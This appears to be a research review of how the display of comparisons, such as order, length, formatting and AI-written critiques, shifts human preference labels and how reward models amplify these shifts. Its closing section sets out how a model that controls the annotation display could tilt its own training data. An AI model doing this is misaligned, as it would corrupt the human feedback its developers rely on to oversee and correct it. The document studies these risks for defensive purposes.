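In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. To know where the errors were, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the programs for around 50 minutes each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. People who used its critiques wrote more complete reviews than people working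 alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone.

The review form came filled in with CriticGPT's comments, and these contractors deleted some of them about as often as they kept them all. Programmers had almost an hour and could run the code or consult a manual, while the annotators sorting quotes into themes had about a minute per quote and nothing to check a suggestion against.

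McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data, most of them not about code, that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers similarly poorly.

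The gap between 24% and 6% can't all be due to better judgement. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged as faulty, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If 6 answers in 100 were poor and CriticGPT flagged 25, including all 6, then 24% of the flagged answers would be poor even if no critique had changed anyone's mind. The flags would still be useful because they would show reviewers where to look. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems that weren't real, because this test, unlike the one with inserted bugs, had no independent record of the errors.

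CriticGPT invented bugs more often than human reviewers did. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. They measured how many bugs people caught but not how well a model performed after training on the assisted labels, because that would have cost too much. They warned that critiques might remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones into the labels.

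*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the problem that raters may be unable to tell whether a critique is accurate. It suggests having a second AI criticise the critique, an approach known as debate. This helps only if the exchange ends in a claim the rater can judge.

### Separating help from steering

Whether annotators can check a rationale depends on what evidence they have and how long checking takes. In Si, Goyal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 people judged whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, using facts from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims, one also read ten Wikipedia passages chosen by a search system, and one also read ChatGPT's explanation, based on the same passages, of why the claim was true or false.

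| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | When ChatGPT's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People judged claims about as accurately with explanations as with passages, and explanations cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing. Many said the explanations looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how models explain their own answers, uses the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right.

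The overall benefit therefore depends on how often the explanation is right. Compared with reading the passages, an explanation raised people's accuracy by 8 points when it was right and lowered it by 19 points when it was wrong. These effects cancel out if 70% of explanations are right, and ChatGPT's were right for 78% of the claims. The 70% threshold is a rough estimate because each group had only 16 people, and it would be higher where the model's mistakes are more persuasive.

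Readers who don't know a subject can still check an explanation for contradictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies in the explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers. This protection weakens as explanations get more coherent. A step like the tournament that Yan and colleagues used removes contradictions from a comparison but can leave false statements in place, so readers lose a warning sign.

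In the same fact-checking experiment, Si and colleagues gave another group two ChatGPT explanations, one for each verdict, without saying which was correct. This significantly reduced people's trust in wrong explanations, but they were still no more accurate overall than people who read the passages. A model arguing against a true claim has to argue badly, and readers can sometimes see this. For example, ChatGPT argued against the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by writing that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicted the claim.

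When two responses are similar in quality, there may be no bad argument to spot, because something true can be written for and against each. The ratings from Palta and colleagues suggest that arguments on both sides could then make a small but real difference seem smaller. An accurate critique can also bias the choice. Suppose both responses contain a minor error and the form shows a critique of only one. An annotator who verifies every word of the critique will still tend to choose the other response, unaware that it also has an error.

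Saunders and colleagues found signs that such omissions can be unintentional. Their models could sometimes recognise that an answer was flawed but not describe the flaw, and this gap did not clearly close as the models got larger. Critics may therefore find errors more easily in one kind of response than in another. If the response to critique is chosen at random, the resulting bias averages out over many pairs, as order effects do when order is randomised, but it accumulates if the system chooses.

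To measure whether rationales help annotators or steer them, researchers could plant a known error in one response of each pair, show the rationales to half of the annotators, and count how often each half prefers the response without the error. They could also show rationales for pairs of equal quality, where any consistent shift towards the response favoured by the rationale would be steering.

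## When a presentation effect is an error and when it is a preference

Whether a changed label is an error depends on why the presentation changed the annotator's choice. An annotator may choose differently because a response moved to the other side of the screen, because a list made it easier to follow, or because a critique revealed a mistake in the response. Few people would call all of these changes errors.

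### The argument that shifted labels are wrong

The case against shifted labels runs as follows:

1. The annotator has a preference between what the two responses convey.
2. The display gives no reason to change that preference.
3. The choice changed when only the display changed.
4. So the label is wrong.

Even if the premises hold, they don't fully support the conclusion. Two contradictory labels can't both record the preference, but the contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators found offensive language in 40.0% of tweets when they answered two questions on one screen, and in 33.8% under a different question order. Neither layout is a neutral standard for correcting the other. Whether the premises hold also depends on the case.

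Users don't care where a response sat on an annotator's screen, so its position is no reason to choose it. But when swapping two responses changes the annotator's choice, the annotator may not have a preference between them. If the responses are equally good, position decides the choice and the label turns a tie into a win. An annotator who accepts the upper response without reading the lower one hasn't formed a preference either.

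Suppose a 100-word answer only restates the advice of a 50-word one. The extra words take time to read, which is a reason to prefer the short answer. Someone might still prefer the long one because the restatement made an unfamiliar idea clear. Someone else might pick it because its length makes it seem more accurate. Both choices produce the same label, but the second person has a false belief about the answer.

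Good formatting is a legitimate reason to prefer a response, because the user receives the layout along with the words, and numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking or repairing a bicycle. Formatting becomes a source of error if the annotator takes tidy headings as a sign of accuracy, or sees bold type where the user will see stray asterisks.

An annotator who wants a correct answer might pick response A, then read a critique that identifies a false claim in it, check the claim and switch to B. The critique changed the choice by supplying evidence, and the label collected without it was wrong. If the critique had been false, switching to B would have been an error.

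### Choices with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (ICML 2026), question whether annotators have a preference at all. The Kanye West ratings mentioned earlier come from this paper.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when surveys asked people the same policy question months apart, many people's answers were almost unrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes, meaning replies from people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Later research found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate describe the same outcome but lead to different choices.

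Ghafouri and colleagues add a category for measurement artifacts, in which the task itself fails. An annotator may not have read the response, or two annotators may use "helpful" to mean different things. Researchers can't detect this difference in meaning by repeating the question, because each annotator applies their own meaning consistently.

They looked for these categories in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points, and sorted the cases by hand.

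| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A suggestion to stop discussing slavery, scored 90 and 59 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a remark about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

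The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all PRISM ratings. The sorting also depends on judgement, because the researchers called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference behind the scores. It is therefore unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges ended up there. Some participants in those cases may have been scoring the whole conversation rather than the greeting.

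It is unclear from the paper how common such inconsistency is. The main text gives a rate of 19.9% among similar pairs in PRISM, while a check in the appendix gives about 55%. Only 65 of the initial 136 cases involved identical responses, so many of the differences may have been reasonable reactions to different text.

### The 18.6% of harm labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in their second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In that dataset, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. These are ratings of requests, not choices between responses, but they show what can happen when developers filter annotators this way.

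To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, instead of repeating prompts. They calculated the variance of each person's ratings within a theme and divided it by the variance of that person's ratings on an equal number of randomly drawn prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

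This measure can make careful judgement look inconsistent. Li and colleagues wrote milder and more severe versions of requests, so ratings within a theme should vary. Someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's would get a higher ratio than someone who rates every prompt about children near 100. The second person would also give higher harm ratings on average, which may partly explain why the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half.

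The published 18.6% also needs care because it seems to combine two counts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority votes among five annotators, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from all of them, flipped the result for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The two counts together make 18.7%, but only the first measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

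Flips should also be more common here than in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts. A flip can't be assumed to be a correction, because no evidence outside the ratings shows that the filtered majority was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### A weak preference or none

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that inconsistency is normal. Someone who chooses response A in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference for it. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this inconsistency and converts the 75% into a score gap of 1.10.

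Someone who chooses one response over another 75% of the time would often look inconsistent in a repeat test. If their two choices are independent, they match 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 plus 0.25 × 0.25). In Ghafouri and colleagues' formal account, someone with a genuine preference should agree with themselves almost always, and agreement near 50% suggests a non-attitude. By that standard, a 75% preference looks closer to no preference than to a genuine one.

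The repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fit the reply fairly well. They matched 68.0% of the time overall, as they would if people picked their favourite 80% of the time on every pair. The 58.6% match rate for slight preferences implies that people picked their favourite about 71% of the time. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on pairs where someone had called a response "much better". This makes the test data cleaner but discards weak preferences along with choices that reflect no preference.

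Ghafouri and colleagues respond to a similar argument, that a better model of noise could account for the inconsistency. They are sympathetic, but object that noise models assume random errors that cancel out, whereas these errors follow surface features or the design of the task. Their taxonomy also allows for weak preferences, since it treats constructed preferences as a weak signal rather than no signal.

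Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how the 75% of contexts differ from the other 25%. If an annotator picks A 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, they favour A in both orders, and the 75% average is a fair summary. If they instead always pick A in three layouts and never in a fourth, the 75% depends on which layouts the researcher included, and a developer who used only the fourth would see them choose B every time.

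In PluriHarms, rewording a prompt could change individual ratings with or without shifting the average. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22.2% of people gave ratings that far apart, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording moved ratings in one direction overall.

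Even the reactor result has another possible explanation. One prompt asks to "rapidly increase reactivity" and the other to maximise power output, and a reader could reasonably find the first more alarming. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so the individual differences combine the effect of wording with raters' ordinary inconsistency. The evidence supports the reply for the app questions but does not settle the reactor case.

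### Changes in the annotator's own state

An annotator's choice may also shift when nothing on the screen has changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or exposure to distressing material can change which responses annotators reward. They expect strained annotators to favour responses that offer immediate acknowledgement and unconditional validation and delay advice.

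One model multiplies the share of labels from strained annotators by the shift in their choices. If 20% of labels come from strained annotators, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points, the overall rate rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Adding more annotators from the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. If their judgements are correlated, the average also becomes less precise. With 1,000 people in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

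These figures are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that the effect exists in preference data. They cite documented strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who often work under similar contracts, and psychological research on how mood affects judgement. Testing the most direct of their five predictions, that a preference for validation grows with exposure, requires records that only companies hold. Their planned pilot would check whether they can measure the predicted style in model responses, but could not show that annotators' states caused it.

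Other annotation tasks offer some support for the broader idea that judgement drifts:

- In image labelling, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a worker who was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers picked this worker to illustrate drift, so the case shows only that it happens.
- In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), two of three annotators gave steadily longer runs of identical labels in later batches, as agreement fell.
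- An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective texts in a row.

None of these cases involves stress or a taste for validation, but they weaken one of Ghafouri and colleagues' arguments. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains their PluriHarms results, because annotators who failed attention checks had already been dropped. But another image labeller, who passed eight of ten attention checks, also performed worse in the second half of a session before partly recovering.

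It is easy to call drift an error for images, which have right answers, but harder for responses to a grieving user. A strained annotator might reward empty reassurance, or might understand better than a rested one what a distressed person wants to hear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest clinical best practice and considered reflection as standards, but the two could conflict.

### Three tests and where they mislead

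One way to tell an error from a preference is to ask whether the person would stand by the choice. Researchers could show an annotator both displays and the contradictory choices they made, then ask which choice to keep. Hardly anyone would defend choosing a response because it was on the left, but many would defend choosing one because they could follow its layout. This test is weak because people are poor judges of their own choices. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences. Someone who doesn't notice that a choice isn't theirs may also defend one that the display produced. It would be safer to have annotators write down their criteria before they see the responses, and the paper recommends protocols of this kind.

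A presentation effect that shrinks when people have more time may be an error. For example, if people prefer the upper response because they stop reading early, the preference should shrink when researchers make them read both. But this test can mislead in either direction. A clear layout may matter less to someone with ten minutes to spare and still be a real benefit to a user in a hurry. And a person who lacks the knowledge to check a long, wrong explanation may find it just as convincing after ten minutes as after one.

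**Does correcting the effect improve agreement with an independent measure?** This test is clearest when one response contains a planted error, because the right label is known in advance. The measure has to come from outside the annotation process. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, a reward model tested on more labels from the same annotators would look accurate even if presentation had shifted all their choices in the same way. The measure also has to cover the benefits that presentation could provide. Adjusting Compar:IA's ranking for formatting brought it no closer to capability benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure whether an answer is easy to read. Testing that would require measuring how much readers understood or how quickly they finished a task.

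### How strong the case is for each effect

The case for calling a presentation effect an error is strongest for position. When the order is random, a response's position gives no information about the response, and few people would defend choosing one because of where it appeared. But many of the affected pairs are probably near ties, so developers should average choices over both orders rather than treat each flipped label as a misreported preference.

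Favoring an answer for its confident wording is an error unless the wording matches how likely the answer is to be right. People reported fewer mistakes in assertive answers even when those answers contained more, so the wording weakened a check that annotators were trying to make.

The case for calling a preference for longer answers an error is strong only when the extra words add nothing and readers take them as a sign of accuracy. In ordinary votes, longer answers are often also more complete. The case is weakest for formatting, because the layout is part of what the user receives. A developer who wants to discount a formatting preference needs evidence that the formatting hid errors or made people overrate accuracy.

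Whether a rationale's effect is an error depends on what the rationale contains. A critique that helps an annotator notice a real mistake in a response improves the label. There is a strong case for calling the effect an error when the arguments are one-sided, like those of Palta and colleagues, which made people rate correct answers to everyday questions as less plausible. A suggested label given without a reason may be right, but an annotator who simply adopts it adds no judgement of their own.

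The effect of the annotator's state is still hypothetical. Researchers would first have to show that strain changes preference labels at all. They could, for instance, give the same pairs to the same people early and late in a demanding shift, in random order, and compare their choices with those of people who had a lighter shift.

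## What a reward model learns from shifted labels

A bias towards the upper slot and a bias towards bold type can change the same number of labels but affect the trained model very differently, because a reward model that scores one response at a time receives the bold type as input but not the slot.

### Averaging over the two orders

Suppose response A scores 1 point lower than response B on the log-odds scale, so that A would win 27% of the time without a position effect. Annotators see the two in random order, and being shown first adds d = 1.815 to a response's log-odds of winning, which matches the upper suggestion's 86% win share in *Copilot Arena*. When A comes first, its log-odds are 0.815 and it wins 69% of the time. When it comes second, they are −2.815 and it wins 6% of the time. Over both orders A wins 37% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about −0.51 instead of −1.

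A reward model fitted to these labels would still rank B above A, but with about half the true gap. The better response keeps its majority for any gap s and any d. If σ(x) stands for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), A's average win rate is

[σ(s + d) + σ(s − d)] / 2.

Since σ(s − d) equals 1 − σ(d − s), the average of σ(s + d) and σ(s − d) is above one half only when σ(s + d) is larger than σ(d − s), which happens only when s is positive.

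*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general result about "hidden context", meaning anything that influences annotators but is missing from the reward model's input. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against all the others, which is the voting rule called the Borda count. When d is the same for every pair, a better response always has a higher average win rate, so random order preserves the ranking.

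The ranking can be wrong when the position effect d differs between pairs. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 1.2, 1 and 0, and A is so long that annotators rarely read past whichever response comes first, giving a d of 3 in its comparisons. A then beats C only 56% of the time, while B, with no position effect, beats C 73% of the time. A still beats B 51% of the time, but B has the higher average win rate and gets the higher learned score.

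Even a constant d makes each label less informative, because it pulls win rates towards 50%. In the first example, detecting that A usually loses would take about 34 votes without a position effect and about 123 with it (for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level). The table gives the increase for close pairs.

| Order term d | First slot's win share between equal responses | Fitted gap as a share of the true gap | Labels needed, compared with d = 0 |
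|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 53% | Over 99% | 1.01 times |
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% | 1.13 times |
| 1 | 73% | 79% | 1.6 times |
| 1.815 | 86% | 48% | 4.3 times |

The lean in the first row is about the size of the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, and its effect is negligible. When d is 1.815, a developer who recorded the slots can add d to the formula while fitting the reward model. This restores the gaps to full size and cuts the labels needed from 4.3 times to about 2.1 times the number needed with no lean. Some extra labels are still needed because a vote that the slot decided carries little information about quality.

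Shrunken gaps also weaken the last stage of training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty for moving away from the original model by that constant. Halving the gaps therefore acts like doubling the penalty. Developers can compensate with a smaller penalty if they know the gaps have shrunk.

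### Models that read both responses

Random order gives less protection to reward models that read both responses together, because the slot is part of their input.

Wang and colleagues trained such a model with and without a second copy of each pair that reversed the order of the responses and changed the label to match. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, the model scored 88.1 with the copies and 86.8 without them. Nearly all the gain came from the hardest chat comparisons, where the score rose from 76.1 to 82.2, while the scores for ordinary chat and for reasoning fell slightly. RewardBench measures accuracy rather than sensitivity to order, and the copies also doubled the training data, so the 1.3-point gain is only indirect evidence of a position effect. The models in the same study that score each response separately did better, at 91.5 to 94.1.

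Swapping the order of the responses in a benchmark directly tests whether order affects a reward model's judgments. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports a 2026 test in which one pairwise model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following benchmark in one order and 29.6 in the other. A model trained with the responses in random order was much more stable.

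A reward model's sensitivity to response order need not come from annotators. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) attributes much of it to the pretrained language model beneath the reward model, and adds a training term that favours the same verdict in both orders. Ordinary fine-tuning may do little to remove it. In *ConsistRM* (2026), a measure of order consistency rose by 1.4 with ordinary fine-tuning and by 5.3 with a method designed for consistency. More data can also help. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), judges grew steadily more consistent over the course of training.

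### Length in the labels and in the outputs

Randomizing the order of responses does not correct for the effect of their length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this effect from the preference labels through the reward model to the trained models' outputs. They used three datasets: human choices between answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on StackExchange (Stack), and pairs labeled according to the prompt used to generate each response (RLCD). All their language models started from Llama-7B, which is small by today's standards.

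| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the label favours the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward for the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average output before reinforcement learning, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average output afterwards | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to longer outputs | 98% | 47% | 73% |

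To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped outputs by length into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it barely rose, so almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

The human labels in WebGPT favored longer responses the least, but they produced the reward model whose scores correlated most strongly with length and the outputs that grew most. Singhal and colleagues investigated this by tracking how confidently the reward model predicted each training label. Its predictions stayed close to even odds on most pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer response. Length is easier to learn from noisy labels than quality, so a slight lean towards length in the labels can account for much of the fitted score.

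### A few hundred formatted pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how little data it takes to teach a reward model to prefer formatting such as lists or bold type. They started with a dataset labelled by GPT-4, removed every pair that contained the format being tested, and added a few pairs in which the winner had that format and the loser was the same response without it. They then measured how often the reward model scored a formatted response above an otherwise identical plain one.

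With no added pairs, lists won 51.0% of the time. When the researchers added list pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset, lists won 71.5% of the time, and at 0.70% they won 77.5%. Bold type won 57.5% of the time with no added pairs and 88.0% at 0.70%. The original preference data contained no bold type, which suggests that the reward model inherited its initial preference for bold from the underlying language model.

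These pairs are an extreme case, since the two responses differ only in format and every label favors the same format. Human votes are noisier, and a formatted winner usually differs from the loser in other ways as well. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a rare but consistent pattern, but it doesn't measure the effect of an equally small share of ordinary votes.

### How training enlarges a small lean

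A preference for lists in 55% of close comparisons sounds harmless, but it doesn't lead to a model that writes lists 55% of the time. If the last stage of training ran until it found the best trade-off between a higher reward and the penalty for moving away from the original model, the probability of each response would be proportional to

p₀ × e^(r/β),

where p₀ is the response's probability under the original model, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

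Suppose the original model writes a list in half of its responses, the responses are equally good with or without one, and the labels favour lists by 55% to 45%. A reward model fitted to these labels would score responses with lists 0.2 higher. With β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of a list by e^5, or about 148, and 99.3% of responses would contain one. With β = 0.12, the share would be 84%. Actual training usually stops before the optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

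A reward gap of 0.2 that comes from better content has the same multiplier. But a model can almost always add a list or another paragraph, while it may rarely produce a better answer to a hard question. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason why formatting spreads so easily.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) formalizes this account for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sycophancy initially rises if the original model's agreeing responses receive a higher average reward than its other responses, and falls if they receive a lower one. By the same reasoning, longer responses will become more common if they receive a higher average reward, whatever the cause.

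The experiments broadly fit this account. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, outputs for WebGPT averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, but the average hardly changed for Stack and RLCD, so a larger penalty isn't a dependable remedy. Zhang and colleagues compared training on a fixed set of pairs with methods that repeatedly generate and score new responses. Models trained with the repeated methods used more bold type and lists, and after one round on 20,000 prompts the model was about as biased as one trained on a fixed set three times as large.

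Instructions to annotators don't reliably prevent a model's responses from getting longer. Wang and colleagues told annotators to favour the shorter of two equally good responses, but when they trained a language model with their best reward model, its average response grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters with one algorithm and to 1,843 with another. The model that averaged 2,200 characters did much better on a benchmark adjusted for length, so the extra text may have been useful, although the benchmark used a language model as the judge.

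### What newer reward models reward

Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question came with a wrong answer (about 184 words on average), a correct answer (about 171) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477). If padding had no influence, a reward model would rank the padded and unpadded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

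An older model built on DeBERTa, a 2020s language model, picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. However, one of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still gave longer responses somewhat higher rewards across the varied prompts of another benchmark, with a correlation of 0.267 between length and reward.

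All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. People report fewer errors in confidently worded text, so their labels are a plausible source of this penalty, but the experiment did not show that the labels caused it.

Formatting also affects which responses preference models choose. In the training data that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined, the label favoured the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had structure. Preference models trained on that data or used as judges chose the structured version in 89.5% of edited pairs. These figures come from different pairs, so the gap does not by itself show that the models amplified a bias in the labels. The edited pairs kept the content roughly the same, and people also tended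 to favour the structured version. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half for vague or jargon-filled responses.

### Penalties, balanced pairs and split scores

The simplest correction subtracts a length penalty from the reward. For RLCD, this shortened the outputs of Singhal and colleagues' model from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated annotators preferred them to the uncorrected model's outputs only 44% of the time. For WebGPT and Stack, training with the penalty did not raise the reward.

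Developers can instead balance the data, so that for every pair in which the winner is 20 tokens longer there is another in which it is 20 tokens shorter. Singhal and colleagues did this by discarding surplus pairs, with mixed results:

- For Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. Outputs averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated annotators preferred them 57% of the time.
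- For WebGPT, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
- For RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

Discarding formatted pairs has a similar drawback. Zhang and colleagues had to delete 57% of their data to remove bold type and lists. This brought the win rates of both formats close to 50%, but accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

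Splitting the reward into two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, worked better. The model is trained so that the sum of the scores predicts the label, while an extra training term pushes the quality score's correlation with the number of bold phrases or lists towards zero. Developers then use only the quality score. With this method, responses with bold type won 50.5% of comparisons, down from 89.0%, and those with lists won 53.0%, down from 92.5%. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons was 72.8%, slightly higher than the uncorrected model's.

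*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested adding pairs instead of deleting them. The researchers rewrote responses to be longer, more structured or more flattering, and labelled the rewritten version as the loser. This reduced the models' average disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering their overall benchmark performance. But the method treats all of these features as errors, so if people prefer a list because it is easier to follow, the added pairs train the reward model to ignore a real preference.

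Developers can also correct a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between a model's internal activations for padded and concise answers, and removed that component before the model computed its score. They then had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. Across the five models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general prompts. On mathematics questions, the chosen answers were correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%. The correction can also help a model that penalises length too heavily. It failed for sycophancy because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with users who were wrong.

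### When a correction moves the problem

A correction for length bias can look successful on a benchmark and still fail in training. The relation between length and reward isn't a straight line, so some methods fit a curve and remove it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and Zhu, 2025) proposes one such method. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested another and found that it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer reward models gave longer answers lower scores after the correction, and in three of them this penalty was larger than the original length effect. Training depends on differences between responses to the same prompt, so the figure across all prompts was misleading.

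Lamparth and colleagues also found that correcting for one feature can lead training to exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with three strengths of length penalty, with four runs of each. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, the same training left both open-question accuracy and confidence at their original levels.

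They conclude that the pressure to raise the reward moved from length to confident wording, since a shorter answer has less room for hedging and reward models score hedging poorly. The rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy, so shorter answers may also have left out working that helped the model reach the right answer. The reward model in this experiment was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Fein and colleagues found already gave padded mathematics answers lower scores. A length penalty may do less damage when the reward model favours longer answers.

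If the pressure does move to confident wording, the correction could make the next round of human labels worse, because annotators overlook more errors in confident text. A developer who tracked only response length would miss this.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out such a substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from their own re-tests. Twelve others showed better outputs after training but didn't report what happened to a full set of other features, and the other 13 didn't measure the quality of trained outputs. They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can settle the question, even if the true quality of every response is known, because training leads the model to write responses outside that set.

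They recommend training or selecting responses with the corrected reward model, starting from at least two language models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. This test covers only those features, so a preference that nobody thought to measure could still grow.

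## How far a system that controls the display could tilt its own training data

Random order protects a reward model because a response's slot has no connection to its text, but that protection depends on who or what assigns the slots. If a language model, or code it wrote, arranged the comparisons that developers later use to train that model, it could put one kind of response in the slot people tend to choose. The labels would then show a preference for that kind of response, even if people had none.

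Such a tilt changes the trained model only if five conditions hold. The system must control some part of the display, be able to predict which arrangement shifts people's choices, and be rewarded for using that arrangement. The shift must then survive the developers' randomisation, repeated labels and filters, and the reward model must turn the shifted labels into a lasting change in behaviour. All five may hold for one part of the display, such as attached notes, but not for another, such as the positions of the responses.

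### Who controls the display today

In published projects, people decide how a comparison is displayed. *Copilot Arena*'s designers, for example, randomised the order of the two suggestions. But models already supply some of the content. Annotators in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* read an analysis written by the model being trained. CriticGPT's reviewers opened a form that already contained its comments, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* a language model picked the pairs that participants judged. In each case, researchers decided what the model would contribute. There appears to be no documented case of a system choosing how to display a comparison for its own benefit.

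Growing use of language models to write code could change this. The annotation form, the script that assigns the slots and the filter that cleans the labels are all ordinary code, so a model could influence the display without anyone deciding to give it control. The influence could be unintentional. For example, a model-written script might sort the two responses by the name of the system that produced them instead of randomizing their order. The same system would then come first every time those two systems were compared, and a reviewer who opened a few pairs would probably not notice.

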